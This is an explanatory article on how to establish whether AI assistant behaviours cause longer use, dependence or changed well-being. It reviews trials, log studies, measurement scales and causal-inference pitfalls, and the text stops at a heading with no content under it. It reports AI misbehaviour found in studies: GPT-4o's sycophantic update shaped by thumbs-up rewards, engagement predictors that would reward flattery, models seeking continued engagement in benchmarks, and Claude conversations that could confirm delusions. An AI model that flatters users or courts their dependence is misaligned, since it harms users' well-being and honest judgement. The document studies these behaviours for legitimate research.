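# How to tell whether an AI assistant's behaviour causes longer use, dependence or better well-being

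## What it means for an assistant's behaviour to cause a user outcome

AI assistants are programs built on large language models that answer questions, help with tasks and hold conversations. People use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT mostly for practical work, but many also turn to them for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. AI companies and outside researchers therefore want to know how assistant behaviours affect user outcomes. An *assistant behaviour* is a describable feature of what the model says or does, such as warmth, flattery or asking the user to stay. *User outcomes* include time spent, dependence, loneliness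 and well-being.

The question "Does a friendlier model make people lonelier?" covers at least three causal questions, which most public disputes mix up. The first, about behaviour, is whether the same people would be lonelier with friendly replies than with neutral ones. The second, about access, is whether they would be lonelier with an assistant than with none. The third, about use, is whether they would be lonelier if they spent more minutes a day with the assistant they already have.

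The effect of how an assistant behaves can differ from the effect of having access to one at all. Kirk and colleagues tested behaviour by randomly assigning UK adults to versions of one model that ranged from warm and eager to befriend the user to cold and formal. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, though they raised users' sadness at the end of conversations by about six points on a 100-point scale. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested access. In that study, 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and the two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of scores between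 people). Both results can be true, because if warm and cold assistants take the same amount of time away from other people, comparing them won't reveal the effect of that lost time.

The evidence people cite most often about use is a correlation. In a four-week trial that varied features such as voice and personality, longer daily use was correlated with worse outcomes. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* states that the trial's design cannot establish whether longer use caused them. Nolan's (2025) press account, *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, quotes the researchers' word "correlated", but its headline suggests that ChatGPT is the cause.

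"More minutes" is also a vague cause. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, follow the dictum "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a causal effect requires an action that could have been different. A company could raise daily minutes by lifting a message limit, sending notifications or making the model warmer, and each might affect loneliness differently even if the increase in minutes were the same.

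### Potential outcomes and the average effect

The standard way to make such questions exact is to imagine two outcomes for every person. Holland sets out this framework in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) and credits it largely to the statistician Donald Rubin. Let Y(1) be a user's loneliness after four weeks with the friendly model, and Y(0) the same user's loneliness after the same four weeks with the neutral one. These are the user's *potential outcomes*, and the effect of friendliness on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). Holland writes that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", so "the effect of friendliness" has meaning only relative to a named alternative, which here is the neutral model.

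The table shows four invented users, with loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10. Each user picked a model, and a researcher sees only the score in the last column.

| User | Y(1), friendly | Y(0), neutral | Effect | Model chosen | Score seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 9 | −2 | friendly | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 0 | friendly | 7 |
| Chloe | 2 | 3 | −1 | neutral | 3 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | +1 | neutral | 3 |
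| Average | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | | |

Nobody can observe both of Ana's scores, because she cannot live the same month twice. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference* points out that at least half of the information needed for any individual effect is missing. Researchers can still hope to estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over the population. Here it is −0.5, so the friendly model makes these four people slightly less lonely on average.

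The visible data suggest the reverse. Users of the friendly model average 7 and users of the neutral model average 3, a gap of +4. That gap is the sum of two parts:

E[Y(1) | chose friendly] − E[Y(0) | chose neutral] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | chose friendly] + {E[Y(0) | chose friendly] − E[Y(0) | chose neutral]}

The first part is the true effect on the people who chose the friendly model, which is −1. The part in braces is the difference in loneliness that would have existed even if everyone had used the neutral model, which is 8 − 3 = 5. Statisticians call this difference selection bias. Holland derives the same sum for the simpler case where the effect is equal for everyone. Collecting data from more users who sorted themselves in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not shrink the bias.

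Giving Ana the neutral model for a month and then the friendly one would not reliably show how the friendly model affects her loneliness. Holland lists two assumptions behind this kind of comparison, that the response does not depend on when the test happens and that the earlier condition has no lasting effect. Both are reasonable for a light switch, but neither is safe for loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had abstained from AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the comparison group two weeks after everyone could use it again, so one month's condition may well affect the next month's result.

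Random assignment deals with the problem differently. Suppose a researcher draws two of the four names from a hat and gives those two people the friendly model. The six possible draws produce differences between the two groups of 4, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −5, which average to the true effect of −0.5. This works because the draw doesn't depend on how lonely anyone is or would become, so apart from the model they use, the groups differ only by luck.

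Luck matters a great deal with four people, as the spread from −5 to 4 shows, but much less with thousands. Kirk and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the effect of the warm versions on social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations.

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect doesn't show how the effect differs between people. A teaching example in *A Definition of Causal Effect* lists both potential outcomes for twenty members of Zeus's family: whether each would die within five years with the treatment, and whether each would die without it. Ten would die if everyone were treated and ten would die if nobody were, so the average effect is zero. Yet the treatment would change the outcome for twelve of them, killing six and saving six. Similarly, if a study finds that an assistant's friendliness has no average effect on loneliness, friendliness may still help some users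 and harm others.

### What can distort a comparison

Without randomisation, the first worry is a *confounder*, a cause of both the assistant's behaviour and the user's outcome. For example, a break-up can make someone lonely and also lead them to write about their feelings, which draws warmer replies. Warm replies and loneliness then rise together even if neither affects the other. A researcher who knows about the break-up can compare users who are alike in that respect, but conversation logs record it only if the user mentions it.

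*Reverse causation* means that the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. For example, heavy chatbot use may make people lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to seek an emotional bond with a chatbot (MIT Media Lab, *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*).

A *mediator* is a step on the path from cause to outcome. If an assistant makes people lonelier because they see less of their friends, time with friends is a mediator. Zhao and colleagues found signs of such a path in an exploratory analysis. People who gave up AI socialised more after one week, and this appeared to account for part of their lower loneliness at the end of the study. Comparing only people who socialise the same amount removes that part of the effect from the estimate.

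A mediator is one kind of *post-treatment variable*, which is anything the behaviour may already have changed by the time someone measures it, such as the length of a conversation or whether the user is still active. Selecting or adjusting on one can bias even a randomised comparison, and the mistake is easy to make because the variable often looks like an ordinary fact about the user. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tunes the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for *engagement*, meaning measured use of the product. One of its two main measures, engagement depth, averages use only over people who used the product at all during the test week. If 50 people spend 20 minutes each with the old model, and the new model keeps all 50 at 20 minutes but attracts another 25 who stay for five, average depth falls from 20 minutes to 15, although nobody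 has cut back. Meta also reports engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which users were active, which would rise in this example.

### Stating the estimand

An *estimand* is the exact causal quantity a study tries to estimate. The main point of *What Is Your Estimand?* is that researchers must define this quantity without reference to any statistical model before they argue about how to estimate it. To study an assistant's effect on a named outcome, such as loneliness, they would need to specify the change in the assistant's behaviour, the comparison, the population and the time span.

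A claim about the effect of making an assistant friendlier needs to specify how much friendlier, and compared with what. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked with a moderately warm model and was lower with the warmest. Their main comparison was between warm and cold versions, but a company considering making its ordinary model a little warmer needs to compare the new version with the ordinary one. Zhao and colleagues chose one day without AI as the comparison for two weeks without it, partly to keep drop-out rates similar in the two groups.

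The results of a trial that introduces people to an assistant apply only to new adopters, as Zhao and colleagues note. Their own participants already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and the drop in loneliness was larger among those with older accounts. Participants also had to be willing to stop using ChatGPT for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who would find stopping hardest.

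An assistant's effect on users can shrink or grow with repeated use. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of the warm models rated them 11 points more engaging than users of the cold models rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A single conversation with a warm model had no detectable effect a month later on users' desire for future AI companionship, but four weeks of conversations raised it by almost six points. A one-day study would have overestimated the appeal of warmth and missed the increased desire for AI companionship.

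### Why developers need the right answer

Developers tune assistants partly on how users react, so a model learns to do more of whatever seems to cause a good reaction. A mistake about what caused the reaction can therefore affect how the next model behaves.

Nie and colleagues report problems with predictors that Meta trained to estimate whether, after a given reply, the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. Users typically gave the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-night wishes also cluster. The ending is therefore a confounder, and a model trained to maximise predicted thumbs-up would learn to flatter. The predictors also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns, so a reply could get credit for satisfaction it had not produced. The team judged such predictors unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement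 learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring replies. It still used two of them to help choose candidate replies for the training data, so the signals have some influence on later models.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which likely made this behaviour worse. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, had looked favourable, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Even if the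 test was free of confounding and users really liked the new version, the result would have been weak evidence of its effect on them over months.

Conversation logs and one-time surveys show which behaviours and outcomes occur together, and repeated surveys of the same people show whether the behaviour or the outcome changes first. When a company updates or withdraws a model for its own reasons, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare users before and after. Companies also run randomised tests on live products, usually for days or weeks, and researchers use statistical methods to try to predict long-run effects from the results. In trials that last several weeks, researchers can assign people to different assistant behaviours, or assign some to use AI and others to go without it, and ask them directly about loneliness and dependence.

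## Measuring assistant behaviour, use, dependence and well-being

To learn whether a warm assistant makes people lonelier, researchers need a rule for deciding which replies count as warm and a way to measure loneliness. Errors in either can hide a real effect or create a false one, even in a randomised trial.

### Labelling conversations

Millions of chats are too many for people to read, so researchers have a language model label them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 such labellers that the team's OpenAI members built and ran on ChatGPT conversations.

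They first defined each behaviour as a yes-or-no question. One labeller checks whether the assistant's message contains a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". Another checks whether the assistant expresses a desire of its own. It is instructed to count "I want you to keep talking to me" but not polite phrases such as "I hope you have a great day!"

The model then applies the labels. Five broad labellers check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-doubt or dependence. Twenty narrower ones check for specific behaviour by the user or the assistant, but each runs only if a related broad labeller has returned a yes; otherwise the program records a no. In the standard version, one positive message is enough to mark the whole conversation, and a user's score is the share of their conversations that are marked.

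Running the broad labellers first saves computing time, but it makes the record of the assistant's behaviour depend partly on what the user talks about. If the assistant calls someone "sweetie" in a chat about a recipe, the broad labellers may not flag the chat as emotional, so the pet name won't be counted. Pet names could therefore seem more common with emotional users even if the assistant used them equally with everyone.

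The last step is to check the model's labels against human judgement. People label a sample of conversations without seeing the model's answers, and researchers then calculate what share of the real cases the model found and what share of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags can be low when a behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a pet name, and the model flags 95 of them but also flags 2% of the other 9,900. Fewer than a third of its 293 flags are correct.

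Phang and colleagues checked each labeller against a small set of internal examples but report no accuracy figures. They also compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 users, and users who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad labellers more often. This suggests that the labels detect something real but doesn't show how often they are wrong. To protect privacy, no person read the live conversations, so nobody could check those labels by hand.

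### What a benchmark of behaviour measures

A benchmark tests how models behave in conversations that researchers set up. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test of ten models on 809 behaviours, with six scenarios for each. A second model plays the user, with a hidden goal meant to draw out a failure, and a third judges whether the behaviour appeared. In emotional conversations, the models avoided asking for continued engagement only 1.7% of the time and avoided pet names 13.3% of the time.

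Those figures come from deliberate stress tests. MIT Media Lab states that they are neither rates in ordinary use nor direct measures of effects on users. In real logs, by contrast, Phang and colleagues found that even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people almost never triggered most of the labels. The benchmark also tests models without all the memory, instructions and safeguards that a finished product may add. It is useful for other purposes, such as confirming that two versions of a model differ in flattery before a company tests them on people.

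Human judgement is not always a reliable standard for such labels. Outside experts reviewed 18 of the behaviours, and their majority view matched the model judge's label in 83.3% of cases. But the experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across behaviours, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some behaviours need better definitions before anyone can say whether a labeller is accurate.

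### Why minutes of use are not enough

Even measuring minutes of use requires a rule for counting the time between messages. In the four-week ChatGPT trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together, Phang and colleagues counted the time between two messages if it was under a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. Someone who spends five minutes reading a reply and typing a long answer is therefore recorded as using the assistant for 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues note that this can lower the estimate, particularly for text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with an expressive voice. Part of the difference may come from the counting rule.

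Even a perfect measure of time spent with an assistant would not show whether using it helps or harms someone. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use may be using an assistant for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions. A programmer may use an assistant for four hours a day and happily leave it at work, while someone else talks to it for ten minutes each night and cannot sleep without doing so. The second person is closer to *dependence*, which means distress without the assistant or difficulty controlling or reducing use.

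In the ChatGPT trial, longer use was correlated with worse changes in social contact (r = −0.217). Minutes of use accounted for only about 5% of the variation between participants in that change (the square of the correlation), so they would be a poor substitute for asking about social contact directly.

### The outcome scales

Researchers mostly measure well-being with standard questionnaires. The table describes the most relevant ones. PHQ stands for Patient Health Questionnaire, GAD for generalised anxiety disorder, and WHO for World Health Organization.

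| Scale | Sample content | Scoring | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness, 8 items | "I lack companionship" | 1 (never) to 4 (often), averaged | How often in general |
| Lubben social network, 6 items | Number of relatives seen or heard from at least once a month | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), averaged or added | Usual monthly contact |
| WHO-5 well-being | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Five answers from 0 to 5; total times 4 gives 0 to 100 | Last two weeks |
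| PHQ-9 depression | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | Nine answers from 0 to 3; total 0 to 27 | Last two weeks |
| GAD-7 anxiety | "Feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge" | Seven answers from 0 to 3; total 0 to 21 | Last two weeks |
| Affective Dependence Scale, 9 items | Distress at separation; feeling a need for the chatbot | 1 to 5, averaged | In the ChatGPT trial, first asked after week 1 |
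| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control | 1 to 5, averaged | In the ChatGPT trial, first asked after week 1 |

Higher scores are better on the Lubben and WHO-5 scales and worse on the others. PHQ-9 and GAD-7 screen for symptoms, and a score of 10 or more usually leads to further assessment, but neither is enough for a diagnosis by itself.

The period a scale covers and what it counts limit the changes a study can detect. PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so at the end of a one-week trial, half of that period falls before the trial began. The Lubben scale counts the people in someone's life, so it may not detect a change in a user who still sees the same four friends each month but spends half as much time with them.

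In the ChatGPT trial, participants first completed the two dependence scales after a week of use, so any dependence that developed in that week is part of the starting score. Adjusting for that score may remove some of the effect the trial was meant to measure.

Scores on these two scales were also close to the minimum of 1. Fang and colleagues report initial averages of 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use. In such a sample, serious harm to a few people can barely change the average. If scores rose by two points for 2% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would rise by only 0.04. A study of dependence should therefore also report how many people cross a high threshold chosen in advance.

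### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers disagree about what a dependence scale should measure. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found three main strands: addiction or compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Many of the studies used the terms interchangeably. One treated AI dependence as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another described it as generally less severe than addiction.

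Some researchers defend the term "addiction". Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish addiction to escapist roleplay, to artificial companions and to endless searching for information. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also propose a behavioural-addiction framework. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, instead explains people's bonds with AI companions through attachment, the psychology of close relationships.

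A review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies and concluded that they don't demonstrate either attachment or addiction to chatbots. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that attachment in the strict sense has four functions: the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them when distressed, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Problematic use means losing control, letting the habit crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Liking a chatbot or relying on it for reassurance doesn't meet either standard. Attachment or addiction to chatbots may still occur, because the 12 studies rarely tested for the full set of criteria and could easily have missed it. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative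 artificial intelligence chatbots*, also reviews problematic use without treating it as an established diagnosis.

The concept a study chooses affects the questions it asks. Phang and colleagues asked ChatGPT users whether they would be upset to lose access temporarily. Someone who needs it to finish a report or for comfort could say yes. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that several home-made scales may mix these two kinds of dependence.

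According to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, the newer AI Attachment Scale distinguishes emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed the scale with 1,259 people. Hartanto told Research@SMU (2026) that without valid measures it is hard to know whether a study concerns attachment, dependency, liking or trust. A trial does not need to settle the dispute if it measures and reports distress, loss of control and displacement of other activities separately.

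### Random error

Even a good scale gives slightly different scores when what it measures hasn't changed, because people misread questions or answer on a bad morning. A scale's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, so a reliability of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation is noise.

Noise in the presumed cause makes its effect look smaller. Suppose that when the true warmth of an assistant's replies rises by one standard deviation, loneliness rises by 0.20 standard deviations, and that a labeller measures warmth with a reliability of 0.7. If the errors are random, the slope a researcher sees is

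observed slope = true slope × reliability = 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14

The noise spreads the warmth scores over a wider range without changing the loneliness scores, so the line through the data is flatter. This calculation keeps warmth in its true units. If the researcher instead rescales the noisy scores to have a standard deviation of one, the slope is 0.20 × √0.7, or about 0.17. Dividing 0.14 by 0.7 recovers the true slope, but doing so also widens the margin of error by the same proportion and works only if the reliability figure is right.

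Noise in the outcome does less damage. In a trial, researchers know which version each person received, so random error in the loneliness scores leaves the average difference unbiased and only makes it less certain. If the scores have a reliability of 0.7, the trial needs about 43% more participants (1 ÷ 0.7) to reach the same precision as with a perfectly reliable measure. Noise in a confounder is more dangerous because adjusting for a noisy measure of earlier loneliness removes only part of the selection bias, and the rest can look like an effect of the assistant.

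### Errors that differ between groups

Random error has a predictable effect in a simple comparison, but errors that differ between groups can push a result in either direction. For example, an assistant might be warm in 30% of its conversations with both lonely users and other users. A labeller finds 80% of the warm conversations in each group. It also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining conversations for other users but 20% for lonely users, because it mistakes their sad messages for warmth from the assistant. It therefore labels 38% of lonely users' conversations as warm and 27.5% of other users', although the true rates are equal.

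Suppose an assistant is warm in 40% of its conversations with lonely users and 30% of its conversations with other users. In both groups, the labeller wrongly marks 5% of the conversations that aren't warm as warm. But it finds only 50% of the warm conversations with lonely users, compared with 80% of those with other users. It would then label 23% of conversations with lonely users as warm and 27.5% of those with other users, which reverses the true difference. Researchers therefore have to check the labeller's accuracy separately for each group.

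EmoClassifiersV1 has an error of this kind. It marks a whole conversation if it flags a single message, so longer conversations are more likely to be marked by mistake. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will mistakenly mark about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so these mistakes inflate their scores more.

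Phang and colleagues tested a correction that replaces the yes-or-no mark with the chance that a random draw of a fixed number of messages would include a flagged one. With a draw of ten, one flag in a hundred messages counts as 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to other people's, but the overall pattern across light and heavy users stayed similar, so length alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the main results use the uncorrected scores.

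### Who answers, and what they think the study is about

Surveys miss people who don't answer. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses to a voluntary pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website, but the voice mode they were studying was at first available only on phones. They also recruited 2,539 people for a trial, and 981 met the criteria for completing it.

Missing survey answers can mislead even when a company assigns versions at random. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 users are lonely under both a warm and a neutral version. With the neutral version, 5% of all users answer the survey, so 20% of respondents are lonely. With the warm version, 10% of lonely users answer because they feel more inclined to help, while everyone else still answers at 5%. A third of respondents are then lonely, and the warm version seems to have caused loneliness. Paying participants and following up with those who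 drop out reduces this risk, and comparing response rates between versions can reveal the problem.

People who do answer may not describe themselves accurately. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The students may have been unaware of the habit or embarrassed by it, or the researchers may have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship.

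Some survey questions are hard to answer because of the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, one item in the ChatGPT survey asked whether using ChatGPT had changed the user's desire to interact with other people, but users can't observe what that desire would have been if they hadn't used it.

Participants may also guess a study's aim and adjust their answers to fit. Repeated questions about loneliness, for example, may lead them to conclude that the researchers expect AI to cause or cure it. Much of the distortion cancels out when both groups make the same guess, but not when an unusually affectionate assistant reveals the aim to one group, or when people know they are in the group giving up AI. Researchers can keep the hypothesis out of the instructions and ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. They can also record what people do, such as whether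 they choose to say goodbye to the assistant.

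## Conversation logs and one-time surveys

Conversation logs record what users and assistants write to each other, and a one-time survey adds users' own reports of how they feel. A company already has the logs, so it can study millions of conversations cheaply and without changing how anyone uses the product. But nobody assigns the assistant's behaviour at random, so a link between that behaviour and a user's loneliness can have many causes.

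### What the main studies found

OpenAI's study of everyday ChatGPT use focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the model aloud. Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the study covered nearly 40 million interactions. The full paper reports about 36 million automated classifications of just over 3 million conversations, so the 40 million figure probably counts classifications rather than conversations.

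Power users' conversations triggered all the emotional labels more often than other users' conversations, and some of them more than twice as often. The survey showed much smaller differences. Of the 4,076 people who answered, 1,743 were power users, and they were only slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend. Phang and colleagues also followed the labels of about 6,000 power users over three months. Most people's conversations changed little, but those of small groups became either more emotional or less. The team did not know enough about these users to tell whether the model or events in their lives had caused the change.

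Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a chat rarely shows what the user did next.

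Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or invent information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of conversations about software. The team also searched for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

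*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured well-being with a full questionnaire, which neither company's study did. It surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. All were Americans who had used the service for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total.

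People who said they used the characters mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users. The difference was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), apparently in points on a scale from 1 to 7. But people who used the service more intensively overall had higher well-being. When the researchers defined companionship by people's stated main purpose, its link with lower well-being was stronger among intensive users and among those who confided more. The link was not clearly stronger in these groups when the researchers used people's own descriptions of the relationship.

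Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, suggests a possible causal effect that a single survey cannot establish. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who already have low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. They recommend repeated surveys and experiments to find out whether the low well-being or the companionship comes first.

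### The user's words prompt the reply

Confounding is particularly direct in chat logs, because the assistant responds to what the user has just said. A lonely person writes about being lonely, and the assistant answers warmly. If lonely people also tend to use the assistant more, warm replies will seem to cause heavy use.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely. The assistant gives warm replies to 80% of the lonely users and 20% of the others. Half of the lonely users and 10% of the others become heavy users, whatever replies they get.

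| | Users | With warm replies | Heavy users among those with warm replies | Heavy users among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 200 | 160 | 80 of 160 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Not lonely | 800 | 160 | 16 of 160 (10%) | 64 of 640 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 320 | 96 of 320 (30%) | 84 of 680 (12.4%) |

Users who get warm replies are more than twice as likely as other users to become heavy users, although warmth has no effect on anyone. Half of those who get warm replies are lonely, compared with 6% of the rest.

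ChatGPT's voice mode seems to be a similar case. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most emotional labels appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the four-week trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice did not clearly lead to more emotional conversations, and the assistant itself showed more emotional behaviour in text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. The trial is an imperfect check because it gave many participants set topics, but without it, someone reading the logs would probably have wrongly concluded that voice makes people more emotional.

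Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with Claude that might distort someone's beliefs, users most often sought Claude's agreement and then built on it. These conversations also tended to escalate. Researchers can't tell from the transcripts alone whether Claude's agreement strengthened the beliefs or people whose beliefs were already growing stronger kept asking for agreement.

### Who ends up in the data

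A study can also mislead because some users are missing from it. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied changes over a year using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which excluded users who never rate. In this sample, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

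The paper states that the data cannot link the rise to any model version. This is partly because the people who rate conversations may have changed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations show the problem, and that 600 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model cuts those complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the problem's rate rises from 2% (20 of 1,000) to 3.3% (20 of 600), although the problem is no more common than before.

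A shift towards more personal topics cannot explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to share their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. The increase built up over several months, whereas a new model's direct effect should appear soon after people start using it. The new models may still have contributed, for example by attracting different users.

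People who stop using a product are missing too. Suppose a clingy companion app distresses 100 of its 1,000 users, and 80 of them delete it. A survey of the remaining 920 will find 20 distressed people, or 2.2% instead of 10%. Half of the participants in the Character.AI survey had used the service for more than a year, and the entry rules excluded anyone who had stopped using it within a month. When Phang and colleagues examined trends over time, they included only power users active on at least 14 days, so they could not see what happened to people who left sooner.

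Donated chats add another selection problem. Zhang and colleagues paid $20 extra for a chat history, but donors had to install a browser extension and could choose what to share. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), shows that people with lower well-being and people who confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate. This selection also weakens the study's contrast between the 92.9% with companionship-like chats and the 11.8% who said they used chatbots for companionship. The 92.9% figure covers only donors and counts anyone with at least one such chat, while the 11.8% figure counts only people who gave companionship as their main purpose.

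The researchers tried to remove the bias with a *Heckman correction*, which uses two equations. One predicts who will donate. The other predicts donors' well-being and includes an extra term for how they came to be in the sample:

expected well-being of a donor = Xβ + ρσλ

Here X stands for the person's measured characteristics and β for their coefficients. ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on donating and those on well-being, and σ is the spread of the unmeasured influences on well-being. λ comes from the first equation and is largest for donors who had seemed unlikely to donate. If ρ is zero, the extra term is zero and no correction is needed.

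The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. To work reliably, it also needs a variable that affects whether people donate but has no other connection with their well-being, such as a randomly assigned payment of $5 or $40. The Character.AI study had no such variable. The five variables in its donation equation (length of use, two gender categories, age and being single) all appear in its well-being equation too. The correction therefore relies entirely on the assumed distribution, which makes the result fragile. With the correction, companionship in the chats was still linked to lower well-being, but this adds only a little to the evidence from the full survey, and even a perfect correction for donation would not remove the confounding.

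### Adjusting for confounders

A researcher who knows which of the 1,000 invented users are lonely can remove the false effect by comparing users who got warm replies with those who did not, separately for lonely users and for everyone else. Warm replies then make no difference in either group. *Matching* does this person by person, pairing each user who got warm replies with a similar user who did not.

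Exact matches are hard to find when researchers match on many characteristics. They can combine the characteristics into a *propensity score*, the probability that someone with those characteristics gets warm replies. In the example, it is 0.8 for lonely users and 0.2 for the others. Researchers can match people with similar scores, or weight each person by one divided by the probability of the kind of reply they got. Each lonely user with warm replies then counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8), and each of the others with warm replies counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2). After weighting, the 320 people with warm replies represent 200 lonely users and 800 others, the same mix as in the whole population. When researchers weight the people without warm replies in the same way, heavy use is 18% in both groups.

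These methods work only if some users of every kind received each kind of reply. If an assistant answers every expression of grief with sympathy, the logs contain no grieving users who got a neutral answer, and weighting can't make up for their absence. The problem is worse with better-behaved assistants because they respond to distress more consistently.

The methods also remove only the confounding that researchers have measured. Suppose a labeller detects loneliness in just half of the lonely users, because the rest never mention it. Comparing people with the same label then reduces the false effect on heavy use only from 17.6 percentage points to 10.9. ChatGPT's records also lack basic facts that researchers would want to adjust for, such as users' gender and previous experience with AI.

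Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model that included how many close friends and relatives people had and left out how intensively they used the service. In that model, companionship users' well-being was lower by 0.22, less than half the gap in the main model. The number of friends is a confounder and belongs in the model if people with few friends turn to chatbots, but if chatbots cause people to lose touch with friends, it is a mediator and including it hides part of the harm. Both may be true, and researchers cannot separate the two with a survey taken on one day.

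### Checking for confounders nobody measured

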